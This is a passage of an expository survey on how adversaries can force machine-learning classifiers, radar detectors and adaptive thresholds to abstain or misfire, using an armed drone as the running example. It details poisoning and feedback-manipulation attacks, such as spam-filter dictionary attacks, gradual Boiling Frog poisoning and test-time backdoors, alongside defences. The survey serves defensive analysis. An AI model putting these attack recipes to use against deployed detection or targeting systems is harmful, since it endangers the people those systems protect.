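- Nominal error is the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong or abstains on.
- Adversarial error is the share of tampered inputs on which it gives a wrong answer.

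Widening the range of inputs on which a classifier abstains always raises its nominal error and lowers its adversarial error. The wider range takes in some clean inputs that the classifier would have classified correctly, which now count as errors, and some tampered inputs that it would have misclassified, which no longer do. A theorem establishes this for two categories with a fixed boundary between them, and the same trade-off appeared with more categories in tests on handwritten digits.

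Al Makdah and colleagues count abstaining on a tampered input as a success, because the classifier has avoided a mistake, though they acknowledge that other definitions are possible. In an invented example, a classifier given 100 tampered pictures of tanks gets 30 wrong, abstains on 40 and gets 30 right. After its designer raises the threshold, it gets 10 wrong, abstains on 80 and gets 10 right. The adversarial error has fallen from 30 to 10 per cent, but an enemy who wanted the classifier to abstain now succeeds twice as often.

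*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows the enemy to choose any test inputs, with full knowledge of the classifier. Its algorithm, Rejectron, receives labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled test examples. It looks for an alternative rule that agrees with the classifier on the training examples but disagrees on many of the test examples, and rejects the inputs where the two differ. This catches an enemy who finds one mistake and repeats it many times.

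The guarantee limits wrong answers on the test inputs and rejections of clean inputs. It sets no fixed limit on rejections of hostile ones. One general bound is

rejection rate in use ≤ rejection rate on clean inputs + distance between the two distributions,

where the distance runs from 0, if the test inputs follow the same pattern as the training data, to 1, if the two have nothing in common. Suppose the classifier rejects 2 per cent of clean pictures, and an enemy supplies half the pictures in use, all unlike anything in training. The bound then allows it to reject 52 per cent. If the enemy supplies all of them, the bound exceeds 100 per cent and guarantees nothing. Goldwasser and colleagues accept this because some test inputs are impossible to classify reliably.

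Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, study a learner that labels inputs one at a time. Some inputs are random draws from a clean source, and an enemy inserts as many others as it wants, but the learner always finds out the correct label afterwards. If the learner has to answer every time, an enemy can force unlimited mistakes even when the task is only to find a single cut-off, such as the length above which a vehicle is a tank.

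Abstention solves that problem. Goel and colleagues add the learner's mistakes on all inputs to its abstentions on clean inputs. If the learner knows how clean inputs are distributed, this total grows at most in proportion to d² log T, where T is the number of inputs and d is the VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how flexible the family of possible rules is, and it is 1 for a single cut-off.

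Later work scored learners by the same total. Heinzler corrected parts of the proofs and extended the approach to cut-offs with noisy labels. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave a guarantee for any family of finite VC dimension when the learner doesn't know the clean distribution, if the enemy fixes its inputs in advance. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, proved that without knowledge of that distribution, the total must grow at least in proportion to the square root of T for some families, even at a VC dimension of 1.

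The newest results are strong on their own terms. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, give a learner that abstains when either possible label would leave much uncertainty, and otherwise predicts in such a way that a mistake removes a fixed share of the uncertainty. For a single cut-off and a million inputs, their formula allows at most 48 mistakes and an average of no more than two clean abstentions, if the learner knows the clean distribution. If it doesn't, and the enemy fixes its inputs in advance, the learner can aim for roughly 1,000 of each. It can also accept about 32,000 clean abstentions to get the mistakes down to about 32. (These last figures ignore constants.)

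None of this limits induced abstention. If 900,000 of the million inputs are hostile, the learner can abstain on all of them and still satisfy the guarantee. Goel and colleagues mention a possible extension with penalties, but its purpose would be to trade mistakes against abstentions on clean inputs.

Counting abstention as no loss is reasonable in some applications. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a computer that guesses which way a program will branch so that it can start work early. If it doesn't guess, it waits for the answer, as a computer without this feature always does. An enemy who makes it abstain can take away the head start but can't make it slower than normal. A drone that waits may lose its target, so counting its abstentions as no loss would leave out its main loss.

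Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, criticise the practice of not penalising refusals. They tested CCAT, an existing defence, on pictures of handwritten digits. It rejected only 1.82 per cent of clean pictures and did well on the usual measure, which counts the rejection of a tampered picture as a success. But for 99.3 per cent of the test pictures, changing pixel values by at most 0.02, or about five of 256 brightness levels, was enough to cause a rejection. This is more direct evidence of lost coverage than the ACE attack provides, though it also comes from altered image files.

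Chen and colleagues therefore charge for rejection according to the size of the disturbance. One version charges the full loss up to a chosen size and nothing beyond it. Another charges

(1 − r/ε)^t,

where r is the size of the disturbance, ε is the largest one allowed, and t sets how quickly the charge falls. With t = 2, rejecting a picture costs 1 if it is clean, 0.25 if the disturbance is half the maximum, and nothing at the maximum.

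CCAT's loss on the digits was 0.168 when only rejections of clean pictures counted towards it, and 0.926 when rejections after disturbances of up to 5 per cent of the maximum counted too. The researchers' own method, CPR, rejects a picture if a small change would alter its label. One version of CPR had a loss of 0.039 under both measures.

But a classifier can still refuse large disturbances with little penalty. Suppose an enemy can change a picture by up to 8 brightness levels, and every clean picture is at least 6 levels from the decision boundary. A classifier that rejects everything within 2 levels of the boundary never gives a wrong answer, and it still classifies pictures correctly after any change of less than 4 levels. A change of 5 levels may make it abstain. If the loss penalizes abstention only for changes below 4 levels, the measured loss is zero even if the enemy can make the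 classifier abstain on every picture.

Chen and colleagues lower the penalty for rejection as the disturbance grows, because a badly disturbed picture may be impossible to classify and rejection may then be the best option. This is a fair way to judge a classifier, but the army that uses it loses as much when a tank escapes under a large tarpaulin as under a small one.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, do charge for every abstention, including those on hostile inputs. Their algorithm receives a whole batch of test inputs and chooses where to abstain so as to minimise the worst loss consistent with its training data. With high probability, the average loss is at most

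c × (share of inputs that the enemy changed) + a term that shrinks as the amount of data grows,

where c is the cost of an abstention and a wrong answer costs 1. In the drone's units, where a wrong strike costs 100 and a referral costs 5, an enemy who changes 1,000 inputs can add at most 5,000 to the total. This is close to the guarantee that a commander needs, because it limits the damage by the number of hostile inputs.

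The bound assumes a fixed cost c, so it fails for a busy team of operators, where the cost rises as the queue grows. A defender could set c to the highest possible cost, such as 25, and the bound would hold but be loose. If the queue can grow without limit, there is no highest cost. Research on queues covers the rising cost and research on attacks covers the enemy, but nobody seems to have combined them to limit the damage that a given number of doubtful objects can do.

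### Lower the threshold or make abstention cheaper?

A lower threshold makes abstention harder to cause. If the drone's classifier identifies a tank with a confidence of 0.97, an enemy has to narrow the gap between the classifier's scores by more than four times as much to bring the confidence below a threshold of 0.75 as to bring it below 0.95. But a drone with the lower threshold will strike contacts that have nearly a one in four chance of being misidentified.

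The defender can lower the penalty for abstaining without accepting weaker evidence for a strike. The system will abstain more often, though, because under Chow's rule, lowering the penalty from 5 to 2 raises the best threshold from 0.95 to 0.98. The tank at 0.97 would then need a check even if the enemy did nothing. A fallback with a low penalty therefore needs far more capacity than the operators have, or the enemy will overload it instead.

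One option is a second look with a different sensor, such as a thermal camera. Assume that a look costs 2, takes 20 seconds and settles 70 per cent of doubtful contacts. The other 30 per cent go to an operator, so operators who can promptly handle 60 referrals an hour can cover 200 uncertain contacts an hour. The average cost is 2 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.5, compared with 5 for asking an operator every time.

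Second looks use up the fleet's flying time. Two hundred looks of 20 seconds take 67 minutes, more than one drone can supply in an hour. A closer look can also expose the drone to fire. If each look carries a 1 per cent risk of losing a drone worth 500, it adds an expected loss of 5, and the average loss rises to 8.5. Asking an available operator is then better. When all the operators are busy, the second look is worthwhile again, because it reduces the average loss to 12.1 if the drones let the unresolved contacts go, compared with 17 for letting all of them go.

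A second sensor also makes decoys more expensive. A decoy that needs a heat source as well as a tarpaulin might cost 20 instead of 10, more than the 17 the defender loses by letting a contact go. The benefit is smaller if one disguise affects both sensors. If software chooses between the second sensor and the operator, the enemy can try to manipulate that choice, as Montreuil and colleagues did with a system that chooses between experts.

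A drone can also keep tracking the contact without firing. This needs no operator at first and preserves the chance of a later strike, and the vehicle's route may show what it is. But if each contact takes six minutes to follow, 100 contacts an hour will fully occupy ten drones, leaving none to search for anything else. A drone doesn't need to circle a parked vehicle, because it can record the position and come back. An enemy who wants to keep drones occupied therefore needs objects that move, which cost more than tarpaulins.

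A circling drone also shows the enemy that it has found something, and gives people on the ground more time to shoot at it. The target may drive into a village, where a strike that would have been lawful on an empty road could endanger too many civilians. If the doubt remains after six minutes, the defender must make the same choice with less time left.

The defender can also set different thresholds for different targets, according to how bad a mistake would be. Al Makdah and colleagues derive a related condition for classifiers that use a single measurement. A designer who must keep nominal error within a limit should widen the abstention range at each edge until widening any edge slightly more would prevent the same amount of adversarial error per unit of added nominal error. Similarly, a defender with a limited number of operators should use them where each referral prevents the most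 harm.

The next table applies Chow's rule to three kinds of contact, with invented costs.

| Contact | Cost of a wrong strike | Threshold when a referral costs 5 | Threshold when a referral costs 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle near houses | 1,000 | 0.995 | 0.975 |
| Vehicle on an empty road | 100 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Incoming object that cannot be a crewed aircraft | 30 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

At a confidence of 0.85, the system always refers the vehicle near houses to an operator, refers the one on the empty road only when operators are free, and shoots at the incoming object without referring it. The threshold of 0.17 for the incoming object is low, but it fits the way Ukrainian crews engage drones that are probably decoys. The thresholds for vehicles reflect only the losses each choice could cause, and the law may forbid the lower ones.

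Separate thresholds take almost no extra flying time, but the system first has to determine what kind of contact it has detected, and an enemy can create doubt about that too. They also give the enemy a reason to put doubtful objects near houses, where each one produces a referral and a mistake would endanger residents. A commander could prevent those referrals by ordering drones not to consider any target near houses unless an operator has already chosen it, but the enemy could then park real tanks there, and drones couldn't select them on their own.

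## Can a threshold that adjusts itself be manipulated?

An enemy can manipulate an adaptive threshold in two directions. It can send inputs that make the system more cautious, so that the system keeps abstaining after those inputs have stopped. It can also send harmless but unusual inputs until the system treats them as normal, then send a real threat that resembles them. Spammers have tried the second method on a civilian email filter. The rest of the evidence comes from theory, simulations and laboratory tests, not from weapons in use.

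Designers accept the risk of manipulation because a fixed threshold can become unsuitable when conditions change. A threshold that suits dry summer roads may make a drone abstain on almost everything after the first snowfall.

### Radar that measures its own background

A radar divides the distance along its beam into cells and measures the strength of the echo in each. Rain, waves and the ground also return echoes, called clutter, so a fixed threshold would produce a burst of false detections whenever the weather worsened. Constant false-alarm rate (CFAR) detection avoids this by setting the threshold from the cells around the one it is testing. Weinberg (2017), in *An Introduction to Radar Sliding Window Detectors*, written at Australia's defence research agency, describes the simplest version, cell averaging:

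1. Choose a cell to test.
2. Skip a few cells on either side, because a large target can spill into them.
3. Average the power in the next N cells.
4. Multiply the average by a fixed number, and declare a detection if the tested cell is stronger than the result.

If the background follows an exponential distribution, the multiplier that gives a false-alarm probability of P in each cell is

N × (P^(−1/N) − 1).

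With 16 neighbouring cells and a false-alarm probability of one in a million, the multiplier is about 21.9. If rain doubles the background everywhere, the threshold also doubles and the false-alarm rate stays the same.

The method assumes that the neighbouring cells contain only background. Suppose one of the 16 contains a return 100 times as strong as the noise, perhaps from a decoy or a second aircraft. The average rises from 1 to (15 + 100)/16, or about 7.2 times the noise, and the threshold rises in proportion, from 22 to 158 times the noise (an increase of 8.6 decibels). By Weinberg's formula, the radar would normally have an 81 per cent chance of detecting a fluctuating target that averages 100 times the noise. Beside the strong return, the chance falls to 21 per cent.

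This resembles abstention without a fallback, because the screen shows nothing and the operator gets no sign that the result was uncertain. The effect is temporary, because the radar calculates a new threshold for every cell and recovers as soon as the strong return moves away.

The usual remedy is to rank the neighbouring cells by strength and use one of them, such as the 12th weakest of 16, instead of the average. A single strong return then barely changes the threshold, because it ranks above the cell being used. The table compares the two methods for the same target and false-alarm rate, with thresholds in multiples of the normal noise.

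| Strong returns among the 16 cells | Average threshold, averaging | Chance of detection, averaging | Average threshold, ranking | Chance of detection, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 81% | 27 | 77% |
| 1 | 158 | 21% | 31 | 74% |
| 4 | 565 | 0.4% | 65 | 54% |
| 5 | 701 | 0.1% | about 2,100 | practically zero |

Ranking loses a little sensitivity when there is no interference, but it protects well against up to four strong returns. With a fifth, the 12th weakest cell contains a strong return, and ranking does worse than averaging. Weinberg notes that designers can choose the rank according to how many interfering targets they expect, but an enemy can partly control that number.

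Discarding the strongest cells before averaging has the same weakness, because someone has to decide how many to discard. *CT-CFAR A Robust CFAR Detector Based on CLEAN and Truncated Statistics* (2025) criticises the mainstream methods for relying on prior knowledge of which cells are abnormal. Its method separates targets from noise automatically, but works less well when targets are only one or two cells apart. *Compensating for Interference in Sliding Window Detection Processes using a Bayesian Paradigm* (2019) instead includes the possibility of an interfering target in the calculation.

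Strong neighbouring cells can also be real clutter. Weinberg simulated a radar window moving from a calm area into a rough one. As rough cells entered the window, the false-alarm rate first fell below its intended level, then jumped above it when the tested cell reached the rough area. Thresholds set by averaging and by ranking behaved much the same way. A radar that ignored strong cells in a real rainstorm would set its threshold too low and give its operators many false detections.

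Despite these problems, averaging is still in use. *Fourth-Order Co-Channel Interference-Aware OFDM-ISAC Sensing in Cluttered Environments* (2026) uses it as the main detector in its simulations and includes ranking for comparison.

### Adjusting after every mistake

Some thresholds do depend on earlier data. A method called conformal prediction makes a classifier return a set of possible answers instead of just one. A clear picture might produce the set "tank", and an unclear one "tank, lorry, farm machinery". If the classifier has only those three categories, the second set rules nothing out. A drone that acts only when one category remains would abstain.

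The designer picks an error target, the share of inputs for which the set may leave out the true category. If the target is 10 per cent, the cutoff is the level that the true category's mismatch with the picture did not exceed in 90 per cent of past cases. The set contains every category whose mismatch is no greater than that cutoff.

Past cases are a poor guide when the world changes, so Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the level after every input:

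new level = old level + γ × (error target − error).

The error is 1 if the set left out the truth and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. A mistake lowers the level, which makes later sets larger and the system more cautious. A correct answer raises it slightly. The rule was tested on forecasts of how much share prices would vary. A fixed level clearly failed for 4 of the 12 stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive rule performed well for all 12.

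An enemy can exploit the fact that a mistake moves the level further than a correct answer does. With an error target of 10 per cent and a step size of 0.05, a mistake lowers the level by 0.045 and a correct answer raises it by only 0.005. Three forced errors in a row take the level from 0.10 to 0.055, then 0.010, then −0.035. Below zero, the set includes every category. The next eight inputs get this useless answer before the level is positive again, and it takes 27 correct answers to return to 0.10.

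After that, the enemy can keep the system useless with much less effort, by causing one error in every ten inputs. Each time the level recovers to 0.005, another error lowers it to −0.040, and the system abstains on the next nine inputs because its answers exclude nothing.

One error in ten is also exactly the error target. Gibbs and Candès prove that over T inputs, the gap between the actual error rate and the target is at most

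(the larger of the starting level and 1 minus it, plus γ) / (T × γ).

In this example the bound is 19/T, so after 1,000 inputs the error rate must lie between 8.1 and 11.9 per cent, whatever the enemy does. The proof considers what happens when the level leaves the range from 0 to 1. Below zero, the set contains everything and can't be wrong, so the level can only rise. Above 1, the set is empty and always wrong, so the level can only fall. The level therefore stays between fixed limits, so its steps up and down have to balance, and they balance only if errors occur at the target rate.

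The guarantee therefore limits mistakes but not abstention. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it weaker than the usual conformal guarantee because it holds only on average over the whole stream of inputs. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) points out that a system could meet its error target trivially by always returning every category, so it also tries to keep the sets of returned categories small.

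Forcing the errors is harder than it looks from the arithmetic, because the sets grow after each one. At a level of 0.005, the set leaves out the true category only if that category fits worse than the true category did in 99.5 per cent of past cases, so the enemy needs a disguise that makes the classifier wrong, not just unsure.

The attack also requires the system to receive feedback that it was wrong. A drone's operator might provide this after reviewing the image, but on a battlefield nobody may ever identify a vehicle that has driven away. Without this feedback the attack fails, but the threshold also can't adapt to real changes.

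### False reports of mistakes

An enemy that can tamper with the feedback doesn't need a disguise. In *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026) studied what happens when noise, lost messages or deliberate manipulation reverses some reports of whether an answer was right. In their tests on 10,000 small photographs in 100 categories, the prediction sets grew as random reversals became more frequent.

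Random reversals push towards caution because most answers are right, so most false reports turn a right answer into a reported mistake. Suppose one report in ten is reversed and the true error rate is e. The reported error rate is then

0.9e + 0.1 × (1 − e) = 0.1 + 0.8e.

The system can bring the reported rate down to the 10 per cent target only by reducing its real error rate to zero, and to do that it must exclude almost nothing. An enemy who chose which reports to reverse would need to reverse fewer.

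Wang and colleagues propose two defences. One is to ignore reports that cannot be true. If the set contained every category, a report that it left out the right one must be false, so the system treats the set as correct anyway. This stops the threshold from drifting without limit, but the system still accepts every false report that could have been true.

The other defence adds test rounds, in which the system deliberately returns every category or none. It therefore knows in advance whether the answer is right, and can check whether the report agrees. It uses these checks to estimate how often reports are false and correct for this. Wang and colleagues prove that the remaining bias disappears over time if reports are reversed randomly and independently, and there are enough test rounds.

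The method's guarantee against a deliberate attacker is narrower. The method divides time into blocks, tests the first round of each, and relies on the assumption that reports seldom switch between true and false within a block. An enemy who recognised the test rounds could report truthfully in those and lie in all the others. The drone's classifier also gives no useful answer in a test round, because it returns either every possible label for the vehicle or none.

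### Getting a system used to oddities

Gibbs and Candès's rule can also make a system less cautious than it should be. Every correct answer raises the level a little, so 40 easy inputs in a row raise it from 0.10 to 0.30. The sets are then so small that they leave out the true category for about 30 per cent of ordinary inputs. The level returns to 0.10 only after at least five mistakes, and for an armed drone some of these could be strikes on the wrong target.

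An under-confidence attack could have the same delayed effect. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a way to alter pictures so that the prediction sets grow at any threshold. Larger sets cause more abstention at first, but they also contain the truth more often, so the update rule would make the system less cautious. When the enemy stopped altering pictures, the system would be too lax for ordinary ones. This follows from the update rule, but the researchers did not test it.

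The best-known experiments on this direction of attack concern internet traffic. A network operator can detect attacks by training a detector on ordinary traffic and raising an alarm when traffic differs too much from it. Because traffic changes, operators retrain the detector regularly, for instance each week on the previous week's data. An attacker who plans to flood a route with traffic can therefore first change what the detector learns.

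Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, simulated this kind of manipulation with real data from Abilene, an American research network with 12 main nodes. PCA, or principal component analysis, finds the few directions in which data vary most. The detector treated variation in those directions as normal and raised an alarm when too much variation fell outside them. The simulated attacker added junk traffic along the route it meant to attack, mostly when that route was already busy. This made the route's traffic vary more, so the detector learned to treat large swings there as normal.

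On untouched data, the detector missed 4 per cent of the later attacks. Adding an average of 4 per cent more traffic along the route for a week doubled that share, and adding 10 per cent raised it to 24 per cent. A slower version, called Boiling Frog, increased the junk traffic by 5 per cent each week. After three weeks, the attacker had a 50 per cent chance of evading the detector.

A follow-up paper, *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), explains why patience helps the attacker. Before retraining the detector, the operator removes any traffic that set off an alarm, so a large, sudden change would be thrown out. A small change stays in the data and makes the next week's slightly larger one look normal. In the paper's tests, Boiling Frog raised the miss rate as much as the faster attacks did, with far less junk traffic.

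Their defence replaced variance, which a few extreme values can dominate, with a measure based on the median. If five readings are 9, 10, 10, 11 and 60, the mean is 20 but the median is still 10. They also set the alarm threshold using a distribution that allows for more extreme values. The new detector performed almost as well as the old one on clean data and much better on poisoned data. Like ranking in a radar, a median protects only while poisoned readings are a minority, so if three of the five readings were 60, the median would be 60 too.

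A sentry camera that learned from the past week's road traffic might have the same weakness. An enemy could drive a lorry with an odd load past it every evening and make the load slightly larger each week, until the camera ignored a launcher of the same shape. The Abilene results make this plausible, but they come from a detector that measures volumes of network traffic, and nobody has shown that the numbers apply to images.

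### Spam filters under real attack

Attackers have tried this against email filters. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) reports that advanced spammer groups regularly mark huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter, with at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. He doesn't say how far any of them moved the filter, so they are good evidence that attackers try to exploit feedback but weaker evidence that they succeed.

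Attackers can also use feedback to make a system reject things it should accept. Bursztein describes how a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017 to push it down the rankings. The equivalent attack on a sensor would be a stream of false complaints that it had approved the wrong targets.

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, tested an attack that makes a filter more cautious. Their target was SpamBayes, which can abstain. It gives each message a score from 0 to 1. By default, it accepts messages scoring up to 0.15, labels those above 0.9 as spam, and marks the rest "unsure". The attacker sends spam containing an entire English dictionary. When the filter next trains on its mail, it learns to associate ordinary words with spam, so the scores of legitimate messages rise into the "unsure" or spam range.

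With 101 attack messages in a training set of 10,000, or about 1 per cent, the filter became so inaccurate that most users would gain nothing from it. But the attack messages were very long. When they made up 2 per cent of the messages, they contained six to seven times as many words and other fragments as all the original mail, so a defender who counted words instead of messages would probably notice the attack.

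The researchers also made the filter block particular messages, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. They sent 300 attack messages containing words that the bid was likely to include. Guessing 30 per cent of the words correctly was enough to change the filter's decision on 60 per cent of the 20 messages they targeted. This kind of attack leaves most mail unaffected, so it would be hard to detect from the filter's overall coverage.

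### Models that keep learning in use

Test-time adaptation changes the model's own parameters during use, rather than only its threshold. The model often adapts by reducing its uncertainty about the inputs it receives, and it doesn't need to be told which answers were right. An enemy therefore doesn't have to wait for or tamper with feedback.

Simple versions rescale the model's internal signals using the average of the latest batch of inputs. As in cell averaging, a few extreme inputs can shift the average used for the rest. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) reviews earlier attacks and reports that malicious inputs can take control of such methods even when they make up a small share of a batch, and that a few can substantially reduce accuracy in standard tests.

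Earlier attacks mostly damaged the model's answers in general or for a whole category, which made them easier to notice. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes an attack that targets chosen inputs and is meant to leave the model's other behaviour unchanged. It creates something like a backdoor in a clean model while the model is in use. Unlike the backdoors that Lorenz and colleagues built to make certifiers abstain, it requires no access to the model's training or training data.

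These attacks aim to cause wrong answers, so they show that an enemy can steer a model through its inputs, but not how much abstention the enemy could cause. A wrong answer from a drone after gradual adaptation may also be more useful to the enemy than an abstention, because the drone wouldn't send the operator a question.

### What defenders can do

The simplest defence is to limit how fast the threshold can move. Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 in their experiments, a tenth of the one in the example above. At that size, an enemy has to force 23 errors in a row, instead of three, before the answers exclude nothing. But a full recovery takes 207 correct answers instead of 27, and once the level is near zero, one error in ten still keeps it there. Gibbs and Candès also warn that too small a step size makes the method behave like a fixed threshold.

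Limiting how fast the threshold can adjust also does little to stop a patient enemy. If a sensor's baseline for normal traffic can grow by 5 per cent a week, an enemy can raise it more than twelvefold in a year without exceeding the limit. The defender has to limit the total change as well.

A floor and a ceiling limit how far an enemy can move the threshold. A commander might let the strike threshold vary only between 0.95 and 0.98, so that no amount of harmless traffic can lower it to 0.90. The enemy can still push it up to 0.98 and so cause more referrals. Narrowing the band reduces what the enemy can gain, but also how much the threshold can adapt.

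A ceiling on the threshold can also cause errors when conditions really have changed. If the radar in the earlier example can't raise its threshold above 50 times the normal noise, its chance of detecting a target beside one strong return rises from 21 to 61 per cent. But if a storm makes the background seven times as strong in every cell, the capped threshold produces about a thousand false alarms per million cells instead of one. Similarly, if adaptive conformal inference can never return every category, the proof of its error guarantee no longer holds, because an enemy might keep forcing errors once the threshold reaches its limit.

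A defender can check a new setting against trusted reference data before using it. Bursztein recommends a "golden dataset", a curated collection of normal content and known attacks that every new version of a filter has to classify correctly. He also recommends running the new version beside the old one on the same traffic to see how much has changed. A drone's developers could keep pictures of tanks, lorries and ambulances, and reject any update that made the drone abstain on too many of them.

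The collection can't test how the system handles vehicles that aren't in it, and it becomes outdated as the enemy brings in new ones. The test may also miss an attack aimed at a few particular inputs. Comparing each version only with the previous one misses gradual poisoning, because each week's change is small. The defender should therefore keep an old version, from before any suspected attack, and compare every new one with that too. But after a real change in conditions, such as a new season, new versions will differ from the old one even if there was no attack.

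Nelson and colleagues proposed a more selective check, which tests how each message would affect the filter and leaves out any that would do too much harm. This greatly reduced the effect of the dictionary attack, in which every message is harmful by itself. The check should work less well when an attacker spreads the harm over many inputs, each of which does little harm. The researchers also tried setting the filter's two thresholds from its data, and drew more cautious conclusions about that method.

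Bursztein would also limit how much any one user can contribute to training. This would force spammers to obtain many accounts, which he says they can buy on black markets. A drone fleet has no user accounts, but it could limit how much one road, one day or one type of object contributes to the threshold. An enemy would then have to spread its tarpaulins over a wider area.

Random variation makes the system harder to predict. Suppose the drone draws its threshold at random between 0.93 and 0.97 for each vehicle, instead of always using 0.95. An enemy who lowers the confidence to 0.94 then causes an abstention only three times in four. To be certain of one, the enemy has to lower the confidence to 0.93, which means removing 0.89 points from the gap between the classifier's scores, instead of the 0.54 needed against the fixed threshold. This makes the attack only modestly harder, and it also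 means the drone may strike one vehicle and query an identical one. An investigator would find that inconsistency hard to assess, and a commander would find it hard to defend if the strike killed civilians.

Randomness is more useful for choosing when to test the feedback than for choosing training data. An enemy can't save its honest reports for tests it can't predict. But if half the vehicles on a road are the enemy's, about half of any random sample will be too.

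Finally, a person can approve each change. Bursztein advises against a direct loop between feedback and punishment, and the same reasoning applies to a loop between reported errors and a strike threshold. A reviewer could investigate why reported mistakes had tripled on one road, while a formula would only count them. However, the drone uses an outdated threshold during the review, and a reviewer who sees fifty small, reasonable changes may approve them all. Operators can also lose trust after many false alarms and then may approve a looser setting too readily.

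An army could save reviewers' time by letting the drone become more cautious by itself and requiring approval only before it becomes less cautious. This would stop an enemy from slowly accustoming the drone to disguised launchers. But an enemy who wanted it to abstain could force three errors, and the drone would then hold back until somebody found time to review it. If the army instead required approval only for increases in caution, the drone would recover quickly, but an enemy could make it less cautious without anyone noticing by driving harmless lorries past it. A defender who has time for only one kind of review has to decide which failure would be worse for the particular weapon.
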